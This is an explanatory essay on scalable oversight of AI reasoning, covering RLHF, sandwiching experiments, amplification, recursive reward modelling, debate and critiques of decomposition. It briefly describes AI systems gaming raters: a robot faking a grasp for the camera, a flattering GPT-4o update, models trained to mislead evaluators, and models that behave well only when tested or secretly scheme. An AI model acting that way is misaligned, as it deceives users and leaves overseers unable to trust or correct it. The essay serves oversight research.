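# Can human oversight of AI reasoning keep pace, and can specialised AI assistants help?

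## What it means to oversee an AI system's reasoning

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, evaluates what an AI system produces or does and has the power to correct it. The overseer may work alone or with the help of other AI tools. For a long time this was not especially hard. Anyone can see, for example, whether a program has labelled a photograph of a cat correctly. Language models learn from large amounts of text and now write software, legal arguments and mathematics. They have made oversight hard because they produce more than people can read, and in some fields their work is better than the reader's own. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to keep the checking reliable when the system is more capable than the overseer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the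 problem as supervising AI that may be better than its overseers at most of the skills a task requires.

### Ratings as a training signal

Human judgement shapes language models largely through ratings, usually by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, in which contractors watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip in which "better things happen". For language models, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Next, the model writes several answers to each prompt, people compare them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with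 the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In practice, developers repeat the cycle and also use ratings from other AI models.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model is used to save human labour. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). If people preferred y to another answer y′, standard training reduces −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This quantity is small when y scores well above y′. The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so if raters prefer a wrong answer, a model trained on these scores learns to give more answers like it.

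In an early example, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the raters saw the scene from a single viewpoint and rewarded what looked like a grasp. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as a visual cue.

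The same thing has happened in ChatGPT, a very widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. Among other changes, the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the changes together had probably weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' clicks can favour agreeable answers. Before launch, the automated evaluations had looked good and a small group of trial users had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind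 of approval that had helped to cause the fault.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, but it raises correctness only to the extent that the raters judged well. Wen and colleagues also reported that people accepted wrong answers far more often after such training, by 24 percentage points on one set of reading questions. That measurement is in doubt because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the remaining text did not contain the information needed to answer the question. When they fixed this in one set-up and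 switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human-rater part of the study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. It is still unclear how much this incentive leads models to mislead people under ordinary training.

People also judge the finished system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in everyday use the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Someone using an agent, an AI system that runs commands and edits files to carry out a task, makes that decision throughout the day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 per cent of plans. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met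 one clearly dangerous command partway through a session, and 13.6 per cent of them refused it. An automated check blocked 89 per cent. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated check, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real work. Users may also reject a plan as a matter of taste. Still, the figures are consistent with people thinking about a few large decisions and approving many small ones with little thought.

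### Results, steps and understanding

Suppose an AI system writes a function that sorts a company's orders by date. An overseer can check the results by running the function on a hundred lists, or check the steps by reading the code line by line. She can also understand why the method works, and then she knows without testing it that it will fail once orders arrive from two time zones.

Any of these can occur without the others. Bad steps can lead to a right answer by luck. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, can confirm a proof that no person has understood. A person can even test a claim without following the reasoning at all. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the user accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most one half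 and the checks are independent, the probability that a false claim passes ten of them is at most 1 in 1,024.

Developers can reward intermediate steps as well as final answers, using a reward model that scores each step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a single step often has an answer that someone can verify immediately. In much open-ended work, individual steps have no such answer to check.

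Understanding is the most demanding standard, and few people test for it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They propose that the staff responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors without AI help, and that work on it stop if they cannot. Staff would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. No laboratory has yet tried the scheme. "Meaningless" is too strong for tasks whose results can be reliably tested. For example, a person can accept a completed sudoku without knowing how the solver found it. The claim fits better where the request itself may have been wrong or incomplete, because a test based on the same request will miss the mistake.

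### Three ways of falling behind

A person can lose the ability to oversee an AI system's reasoning because there is too much output to read, because judging it takes expertise they lack, or because no one can hold the reasoning in mind.

The volume of AI output is already a practical problem in software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the quantity to overwhelm reviewers long before AI output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. In open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, they found that the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in mid-2026 as in early 2024. Where they detected no AI use, another person still reviewed about 80 per cent of changes, but reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46 per cent of their earlier level, compared with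 36 per cent where they detected AI use. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a long routine change may need few, and the pattern may differ in the leading laboratories' private code.

A shortage of expertise is a different problem from a shortage of time. An overseer with a single answer to check and unlimited time may still be unable to tell whether it is right, as when a patient reads medical advice. For tasks that need more expertise than any one specialist has, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) collects complementary labels, which are judgements that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out a heart condition without knowing what the patient does have. With enough of these judgements, it is possible to estimate how often an AI system is right.

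Some AI reasoning is difficult even for specialists to evaluate. Ajeya Cotra (2021) observes in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that the Go program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. A move's strength depends on more possible continuations than anyone could survey. Because a game of Go ends with a score, the program's developers could train it without judging its moves. There is no comparable score for advice on health or policy, and Cotra regards such "fuzzy" tasks as the ones that matter for oversight.

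Extra staff help when there is too much reasoning to review, and specialists or better tools help when reviewers lack expertise. For reasoning too large for one person to grasp, researchers have proposed splitting it into smaller questions (decomposition) or having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge (debate).

### The cost of a check

Much of the difficulty is a lack of time. Given a day, a competent engineer could usually work out whether almost any single action by a coding agent, such as an attempted bug fix, is good and whether it does any harm. But if an agent makes 2,000 changes a week and one engineer reviews them for forty hours, she has 72 seconds for each. On this view, a method of oversight should be judged by how much it improves her accuracy in those 72 seconds, for instance by directing her to the three lines that matter. Delay also causes problems, because an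 agent that waits for approval stands idle, and a verdict that arrives after the action cannot prevent it.

Spot checks make limited review time go further, but they are much better at catching frequent faults than rare ones. If an overseer examines a random 1 per cent of actions and recognises every fault she sees, she has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching a fault at least once if it occurs 300 times, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching a single disastrous action.

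The argument that checking is expensive rather than impossible is persuasive for systems not far beyond their overseers. But properly checking a subtle enough action would cost more than the whole project's budget, which makes it impossible in practice. Harm can also come from a combination of actions that each look innocent, and checking each action separately would not reveal it. Some questions also can't be settled by spending more time on them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers. Human experts are likely to disagree about such judgements. Breaking the problem up still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how far that holds for this kind of research.

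### Checking and doing

People hope that AI reasoning can be checked with little effort because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A proof that took years to find may take a specialist days to follow. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but confirming one is usually quick if the report names the faulty line and the input that triggers it. Computer scientists formalise this idea as the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check efficiently. Most of them believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these questions cannot be answered efficiently.

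Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it depends on the task. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. For some tasks, checking is much harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

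Preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for an exam or a good set of tests does for a program. Evidence from whoever did the work can also help. Someone given only the product of two large primes may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but can do so quickly if the person who multiplied them also supplies the factors. An overseer can therefore insist on evidence and send back work that lacks it. This works well for claims that something exists, such as a bug. But a claim that a program has no bugs covers every possible input, so confirming individual bug reports never establishes it.

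Wei also argues that AI is easiest to train on tasks whose results are easy to verify, since training needs a fast and dependable signal. If he is right, AI will tend to perform well on the tasks that are easy to check, leaving questions like the one about diet to human judgement.

### Sandwiching

Nobody can directly measure how well people would oversee a system more capable than every human, because nobody could grade the results. Cotra proposed testing oversight instead on a model that knows more about a task than one group of people and less than another, an approach she called sandwiching. The less capable group has to get reliable work out of the model using the oversight method being tested, and the experts take no part until they score the outcome. Her main example was whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give advice that doctors would endorse, without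 consulting a doctor.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from specialised exams (the MMLU test) or about a 5,000-word story that was too long to read in full within the five-minute limit (the QuALITY test). They could question an AI assistant however they liked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

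| Who answered | Specialised exams | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the assistant beat both the model and their own unaided scores. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants left for each test after the researchers dropped one person from each group for outscoring the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Even with this feedback, they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident.

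Later work has applied the same design to other tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts steer a model that writes software requirements, and an expert evaluates the document. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind described a fact-checking version in which the raters are weaker than their AI assistant and the experts are stronger than both. Other researchers replace the people with weaker models, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). This avoids the expense of human labels but does not show whether people would make the same mistakes.

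One reader of Cotra's proposal objected that the problem is centuries old and has no good solution, since a business owner who knows no law still gets a worse contract from a lawyer than an owner who does. Cotra agreed that work that only looks good to its judges is a major danger. She was also very unsure what to do once a model surpasses every expert, when sandwiching is no longer possible. She started by assuming that methods that had closed the gap in several fields, for people at several levels of skill, had a good chance of still working for models slightly more capable than the best human. That assumption is weakest for a model that behaves well only when tested, since it could pass every sandwiching experiment and then act differently in use.

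## The view that checking can be divided into steps people can manage

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a public transport network, and an AI system recommends one of them in a 2,000-page report. No official can check the whole report, but an official can check whether the passenger figure for one bus route matches the city's own count, or whether a handful of conclusions about cost, passengers and risk would, if correct, support the recommendation. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike, Jonah Brown-Cohen and others have developed the idea that many hard questions break down into steps of this size. If this is right, a person only has to judge one step at a time, and AI systems can produce the steps and find the doubtful ones.

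The transport decision comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A city could judge an AI planner by its results, but each result would take about ten years. It could also train the planner to imitate human experts, whose judgement may be far from the best possible. Splitting up the question offers a way to get a better verdict without the wait.

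### A person who consults copies of himself

In 2016 Christiano described an idealised version of the idea. A person, whom he called Hugh, has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. To decide between the transport designs, Hugh might ask the machine what each would cost. The machine gives the answer that Hugh would reach after asking it about tunnels, trains and drivers' wages, and each of those answers depends on further questions. Christiano named the process HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH".

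Nobody can build HCH, because it requires perfect copies of a person in an endless tree. Christiano meant it as a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what Hugh would conclude if he could think for far longer than anyone can. A practical version replaces the perfect copies with a model that predicts what Hugh would say after consulting the same model. Christiano hoped that such a system could be as capable as the underlying model and still reflect Hugh's judgement, but he did not know whether it would. He also thought that if Hugh is more guarded about the answers he uses, the system is more likely to serve his interests but can do less.

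Each copy of Hugh has to choose useful sub-questions and combine the answers, which he can do without understanding the whole problem. The research organisation Ought proposed a version for real people, called factored cognition. As *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it, a person splits a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. Both versions assume that many short, separate pieces of thinking can replace one long one.

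### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person receives a question, puts a few sub-questions to copies of an initially untrained model, and uses their replies to write an answer. The model is then trained to give that answer from the question alone. At first the copies return nonsense, so the person can answer only questions she could have answered unaided, and the model learns to answer those. Copies of the improved model then help her answer slightly harder questions, the model learns to answer these by itself, and the process repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a person answering with access to a model M. Training M to imitate Amp(M) improves M, which in turn improves Amp(M).

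A card puzzle shows how ability can grow in this way. Suppose a fixed rule moves each of 64 cards to a new position, and the question is where a given card ends up after many shuffles. The person can look up the result of one shuffle. To find the card's position after 2k shuffles, she asks a copy of the model where the card is after k shuffles, then asks where a card in that position will be after k more. A model that can handle k shuffles therefore allows her to answer for 2k. After five doublings the model can handle 32 shuffles, although nobody has given it an answer key for more than one. Christiano and colleagues trained a model on this puzzle and four similar ones. A hand-written program split up the questions, so the test gave no evidence on whether people can split up real ones.

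To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses sub-questions and combines answers, and it soon takes over most of that work. It needs far fewer examples than a model learning the whole task, because splitting up a question is simpler than answering it.

The method depends on a person with several copies of the model doing better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues think this is likely because human organisations often outperform individuals, and copies are easier to manage than staff because they can work one after another and have no office politics. The method can work even if the teamwork is very inefficient. If ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the model can still learn from their better answers. But the comparison with staff depends on every copy trying to answer the question it was given, which is part of what overseers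 need to establish for a powerful model.

The finished model answers directly, without the tree of sub-questions, and it may reach its answers in a completely different way from the person who trained it. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since solving a problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But it also means that people have checked only the steps behind the training answers, not the steps the model takes in use.

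### Recursive reward modelling

In amplification, the model learns to give the assisted person's answers. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training the model on the assisted person's ratings instead, a method they called recursive reward modelling. An agent, A₁, learns from human ratings on a task that people can judge unaided. It then helps people rate a more capable agent, A₂, on a harder task, A₂ helps them rate A₃, and so on. The help might be a summary, background information or the solution to a sub-problem.

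One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To rate an attempt, a person would have to read the whole book. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so people can train the assistants by rating their work. For the transport report, one assistant might compare the passenger forecast with those of similar cities while another looks for costs the planner left out.

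Leike and colleagues' central assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They accept that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, since someone who cannot answer such a question usually cannot grade a bare "yes" either. But they argue that the assumption holds again if the agent must explain its answer, because judging an explanation is typically easier than writing one.

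They compare the scheme to a company in which each manager assesses only her own staff, with help from other teams, and the company solves problems no employee could solve alone. As the chain of agents grows, people do a smaller share of the evaluation and each human judgement influences more of the result.

This influence makes omissions harmful. If nobody asks an assistant to check whether the transport plan works for disabled passengers, the planner is not penalised for ignoring them. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent list the things to check and another look for gaps in the list. They leave open whether small mistakes in one agent lead to larger ones in the next. If training can keep the errors within bounds, the case for the whole chain resembles a proof by induction, in which the first agent is sound and each sound agent helps people train a sound successor. If each agent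 were 2 per cent less reliable than the one before, the twentieth successor would be only about two-thirds as reliable as the first agent.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving the overseer two AI systems that compete. Both systems, which can be copies of the same model, answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate, since it has learned to choose answers that it can defend.

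Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the procedure with a large change to a computer program. One AI system wrote the change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author defends the function by working through it step by step. The reviewer picks out one step, which relies on a software library, and claims that the library behaves differently. The author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. The judge can now look up which version is in use without reading or understanding the rest of the change.

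The judge should wait to decide until a debater has nothing left to say that would change her mind, even if she feels sure earlier. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason.

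Some of the rules differ from those of a debating contest. Nobody assigns sides, so both debaters can give the same answer. A debater can win by refuting a single point, and a debater who abandons one argument for another loses. When a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, the debaters state how confident they are in each, and an opponent can attack only overconfidence. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may find some of these rules unnatural. For example, if a debater makes one moving point and one misleading one, a judge may still side with that debater after the opponent has exposed the misleading one.

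The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

There is also a theoretical reason to use two competing systems. Computer scientists had already shown that a weak checker can verify the work of a single, much more powerful system if the task has an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main results of this kind do not hold when correctness depends on human judgements that the checker can request but whose workings it cannot inspect. Competition between two systems makes efficient checking possible again. For tasks such as drafting a legal contract, Brown-Cohen and colleagues want people to judge only a small, fixed number of sentences, however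 long the contract is.

### One path through a large tree

Suppose the transport question splits into five sub-questions, each of those splits into five more, and so on for four rounds. That makes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 questions. The 625 at the bottom are simple enough to check directly, for example against a passenger count. For each of the other 156, a person checks whether the five answers below it support its answer. At half an hour per question, checking everything takes about 390 hours, or nearly ten working weeks.

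In a debate, Alice gives her recommendation and the five answers that support it. Bob says which of the five is wrong. Alice then gives the five answers that support that one, and Bob chooses again, until they reach the lowest level. By then the judge has followed five questions, one at each level, which takes about two and a half hours. Irving has described amplification and debate as ways to speed up the evaluation of a very large computation that could, in principle, follow every branch.

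| Times the question is split | Questions in the tree | Hours to check them all | Questions in one debate | Hours to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 781 | 390 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 19,531 | 9,800 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 488,281 | 244,000 | 9 | 4.5 |

Checking one path can be enough to expose a false conclusion. If Alice's recommendation is wrong even though it follows from her five answers, at least one of those answers is wrong. The same applies at the next level, so Bob can follow the errors down to a claim that the judge can see is false. If the recommendation doesn't follow from the five answers, Bob can attack that step instead. If everything Alice says is true, every path leads to a true claim, and Bob has no error to point out.

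All of this depends on Bob choosing the right branch. Suppose there is one error at the bottom of the tree and only one path leads to it. If Bob can only guess, he has a one in five chance at each of the four levels, or 1 in 625 overall. If he picks the faulty branch 90 per cent of the time, he reaches the error in about 66 per cent of debates (0.9⁴). To reach it in 95 per cent of debates, he would have to be right nearly 99 per cent of the time at each level. Alice needs the same skill when she is right. If Bob disputes her construction costs with a false figure, she has to find the mistake behind it, or the judge may believe him. Debate therefore saves the judge time by relying on the debaters to know where the errors are. Researchers call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know it contains an error but neither can locate it.

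### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a theorem about idealised debates. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the algorithm has to answer questions by itself, it can handle only fairly easy ones. If a single AI system can show it evidence, it can handle the questions in NP, whose "yes" answers are quick to check. With two opposing systems, the judge H accepts Alice's answer to a question q if

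∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that Alice can make some statement x for which, whatever Bob replies, the judge still finds in her favour. Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement" and another "whatever the reply".

The theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the question's length, however much time it needs. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, far harder questions, such as whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. According to the theorem, for any question in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that a debate with a polynomial number of statements gives the correct answer if both debaters play perfectly.

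Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If she gives the correct 41,538 for the lower half, she must give 36,962 for the upper, which is two too many. Bob says the upper count is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge adds up a few pairs of figures and tests whether one number is prime. Doubling the range to two million adds only one round.

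Perfect play is a very strong assumption, since it means Alice and Bob can both instantly count the primes in any range. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Later protocols require less of an honest debater but cover narrower classes of problems. For instance, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that honesty is the best strategy for both sides when no argument depends too heavily on a single sub-claim.

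The theorem also covers only how the game is played, whereas debate is a way of training models, and training may never find a debater's winning strategy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters that have to learn how the judge decides from her verdicts. They constructed cases in which competing debaters can never learn the correct answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. In other cases, learners with a perfect judge make at most d mistakes, but if the judge can go wrong in k debates, they make at least some constant times d × k. A few bad verdicts can therefore lead to many more wrong answers. These are worst cases chosen to make a mathematical point, and typical training may go better.

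The judge in the theorem never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that later debate theory treats human judgements as defining what is correct, whereas a real person may get a check wrong. If the judge of the transport debate has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake on each of the five questions, she has about a 23 per cent chance of making at least one.

### Critiques of critiques

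Irving and colleagues arrived at the idea of debate while trying to understand amplification better. They introduce it by noting that a person may miss a flaw in an answer, so an AI system could point it out. The person may be unable to tell whether the flaw is real, so another system could look for flaws in the criticism, and so on. This helps only if the task becomes easier at each level.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, hypothesise that checking becomes easier with each further level of critique. They start from the familiar idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. A critique also has to be produced, so checking a critique should be easier than writing one, and checking that check should be easier still. In their procedure, a critic compares two answers to the same question and gives its own verdict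 with reasons. The next critic compares two such critiques, and a person can join at whichever level she can manage. They tested the hypothesis with human and AI critics and report encouraging but mixed results.

Their example is a long mathematical proof. The first reviewer has to examine every line, but someone assessing that review already knows which steps matter. Similarly, a manager can often judge someone else's assessment of a project that she could not have assessed herself.

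As with bug reports, the hypothesis is most convincing when a critique points to a specific error. A verdict of "no errors" gives the reader nothing specific to check, so she would have to review the proof herself to confirm it. Two critiques can also miss the same flaw, and then anyone who reads only the critiques will miss it too. Debate partly addresses this by rewarding a critic for each flaw its opponent overlooked, so a critic that reports "no errors" without looking carefully risks losing.

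### What should happen as systems improve

If this view is right, the human time needed for each question should grow slowly while the AI reasoning behind the answers grows enormously. Increasing the number of splits from four to eight makes the tree more than 600 times larger but less than doubles the judge's work.

Better AI systems should also make the overseer's verdicts more accurate. A more capable adviser is better at defending a wrong answer, but in a debate its opponent is also more capable, and so better at finding the error. The debaters must be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Developers can arrange this by having a model debate a copy of itself. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that model-written critiques had helped people find more flaws than he had expected, which made him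 more hopeful about recursive reward modelling.

Irving and colleagues argue that once human judges pass some threshold of ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. People above the threshold could oversee far more capable systems without becoming cleverer. Nobody knows where the threshold lies or whether people are above it. One study, summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate did best of four kinds of contest when the gap in ability between overseer and system was fixed, but that success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger.

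Some failures would be visible. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of a debate, the debate isn't converging on an answer. On questions that are too hard, a good debater should admit that it doesn't know and defend that admission, so if debaters often win by admitting ignorance, the method has reached its limits on those questions. A bias that all the judges share would be much harder to see. Irving notes that systematic human bias could bias the result of even a full computation that follows every branch. In the transport example, if people consistently underestimate construction costs, all 390 hours of checking would give a biased answer, and a debate would reach the same answer in two and a half hours.

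Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a research organisation working on superintelligence alignment. He expects a marked change when models pass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. After that, he expects models to increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors, as they do by design in amplification and recursive reward modelling. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says it is unclear whether any of these methods would work for research tasks that people already find hard to judge.

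## The view that some reasoning cannot be divided into checkable steps

Decomposition assumes that if people can judge every small step, they can trust the whole. Sceptics doubt that this holds for the reasoning that matters most. In the transport example, the person making each of the 781 checks sees one question and at most the five answers below it, so nobody sees the whole plan. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that good judgement of the parts may never produce good judgement of the whole. Paul Christiano replied point by point and agreed that the difficulties were real, but not that they were fatal. Two years later he helped to identify another difficulty, the obfuscated argument.

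### Insight that needs the whole picture

Yudkowsky imagines many copies of a bright person who knows arithmetic and could learn algebra in a day. Each copy works for only one day, because training a model on examples of people working for a month would cost too much. He asks how these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. He chose this example because no everyday comparison explains the method well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. In his view, the copies could succeed only by following instructions they didn't understand, like clerks running a computer program by hand.

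Christiano answered that the way to settle the matter was to try it. He thought people could learn to break such tasks into tiny pieces, and he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader asked about them two years later, he said there had been none. Progress was much slower than he had hoped, even on physics questions he considered easier than Yudkowsky's challenge.

How long each person works seems to matter a great deal. One participant in the discussion thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, might well match a single scientist working for a year, but that no number of people with ten minutes each could do so safely. Each newcomer has to absorb what the others have found before adding to it. If that takes two days, a week leaves five for new work, but if it takes the whole week, the project stops and adding more people doesn't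 help.

Ought tested an extreme form of divided reasoning on mathematical programming puzzles. Each person worked for a few minutes, left notes in a shared document and handed over to the next. By one participant's account, people spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. Such short turns made failure likely, so the result is weak evidence about turns of a day or a week.

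Institutions already divide work that no one person fully understands. An aircraft manufacturer can do this with an airliner because its engineers work on it for years, constantly explain things to each other, and divide the aircraft along lines that earlier engineers discovered. A new problem has no such lines, and a poor division hides the best solutions. For example, the cheapest way to relieve overcrowded trains may be to move a bus route, which nobody assigned only to the trains would suggest. Copies of one helpful person would avoid office politics, but even with a shared goal they wouldn't necessarily know what the others need to know. Oversight by decomposition also needs a good division at every level, because if nobody can split or answer one question, every answer that depends on it is unsupported.

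The objection is weaker when applied to checking a solution than to finding one. For problems that need creative insight, Christiano suggested that a search could produce candidate solutions and people could divide up only the work of evaluating them. He recognised that a powerful search might find a proposal that fools the evaluators. He also accepted that some expert skill exists only as trained intuition, which other people could recover only by repeating the training.

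This second concession covers a lot of expert knowledge. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* (2020) that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent sure of something when they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. An engineer who has seen thirty tunnels under old harbours may know from experience that such tunnels run over budget. Barnes and Christiano think debate suits conclusions that people reach by reasoning in steps, and that knowledge learned from patterns in data needs another method.

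### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Yudkowsky's second objection adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room gives fluent answers in Chinese. Searle used this to argue that following a program is not understanding. Yudkowsky accepts that the room as a whole could understand Chinese, but points out that the man has no way to make it order the food he likes. Similarly, thousands of well-meaning people could each carry out a fragment of a plan that all of them would reject if they saw it whole, because good intentions influence only the consequences that someone understands.

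Christiano replied that he had never relied on good parts guaranteeing a good whole. He argued that harmful behaviour is caused by some process in the system that searches for ways to achieve an unintended end. He planned to start with weak helpers that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. A critic objected that even ordinary organisations contain pressures of this kind, because employees have their own interests. Christiano said that he aimed to remove this pressure but did not claim to have done so.

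Checking that each piece of work does its job cannot show that no such process is present. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Tests can confirm that it solves cubes, but they can't rule out that it also does something else, such as sending mobile-phone signals by manipulating the computer's memory. Christiano hoped that a more capable overseer with access to the inner workings of the system that wrote the program could detect such extra behaviour, though he called this a hard problem in its own right.

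Decomposition works better against false conclusions than against hidden purposes. If every answer at the bottom of a tree is true and every step upwards is valid, the conclusion must be true. But a step can look valid when it isn't. Suppose the passenger forecast for a tram line assumes a tram every three minutes, while the cost estimate assumes one every six. Each figure is correct on its own assumption, but a judge who sees only "40,000 passengers a day" and "£900 million" will wrongly conclude that the city can get that many passengers for that much money.

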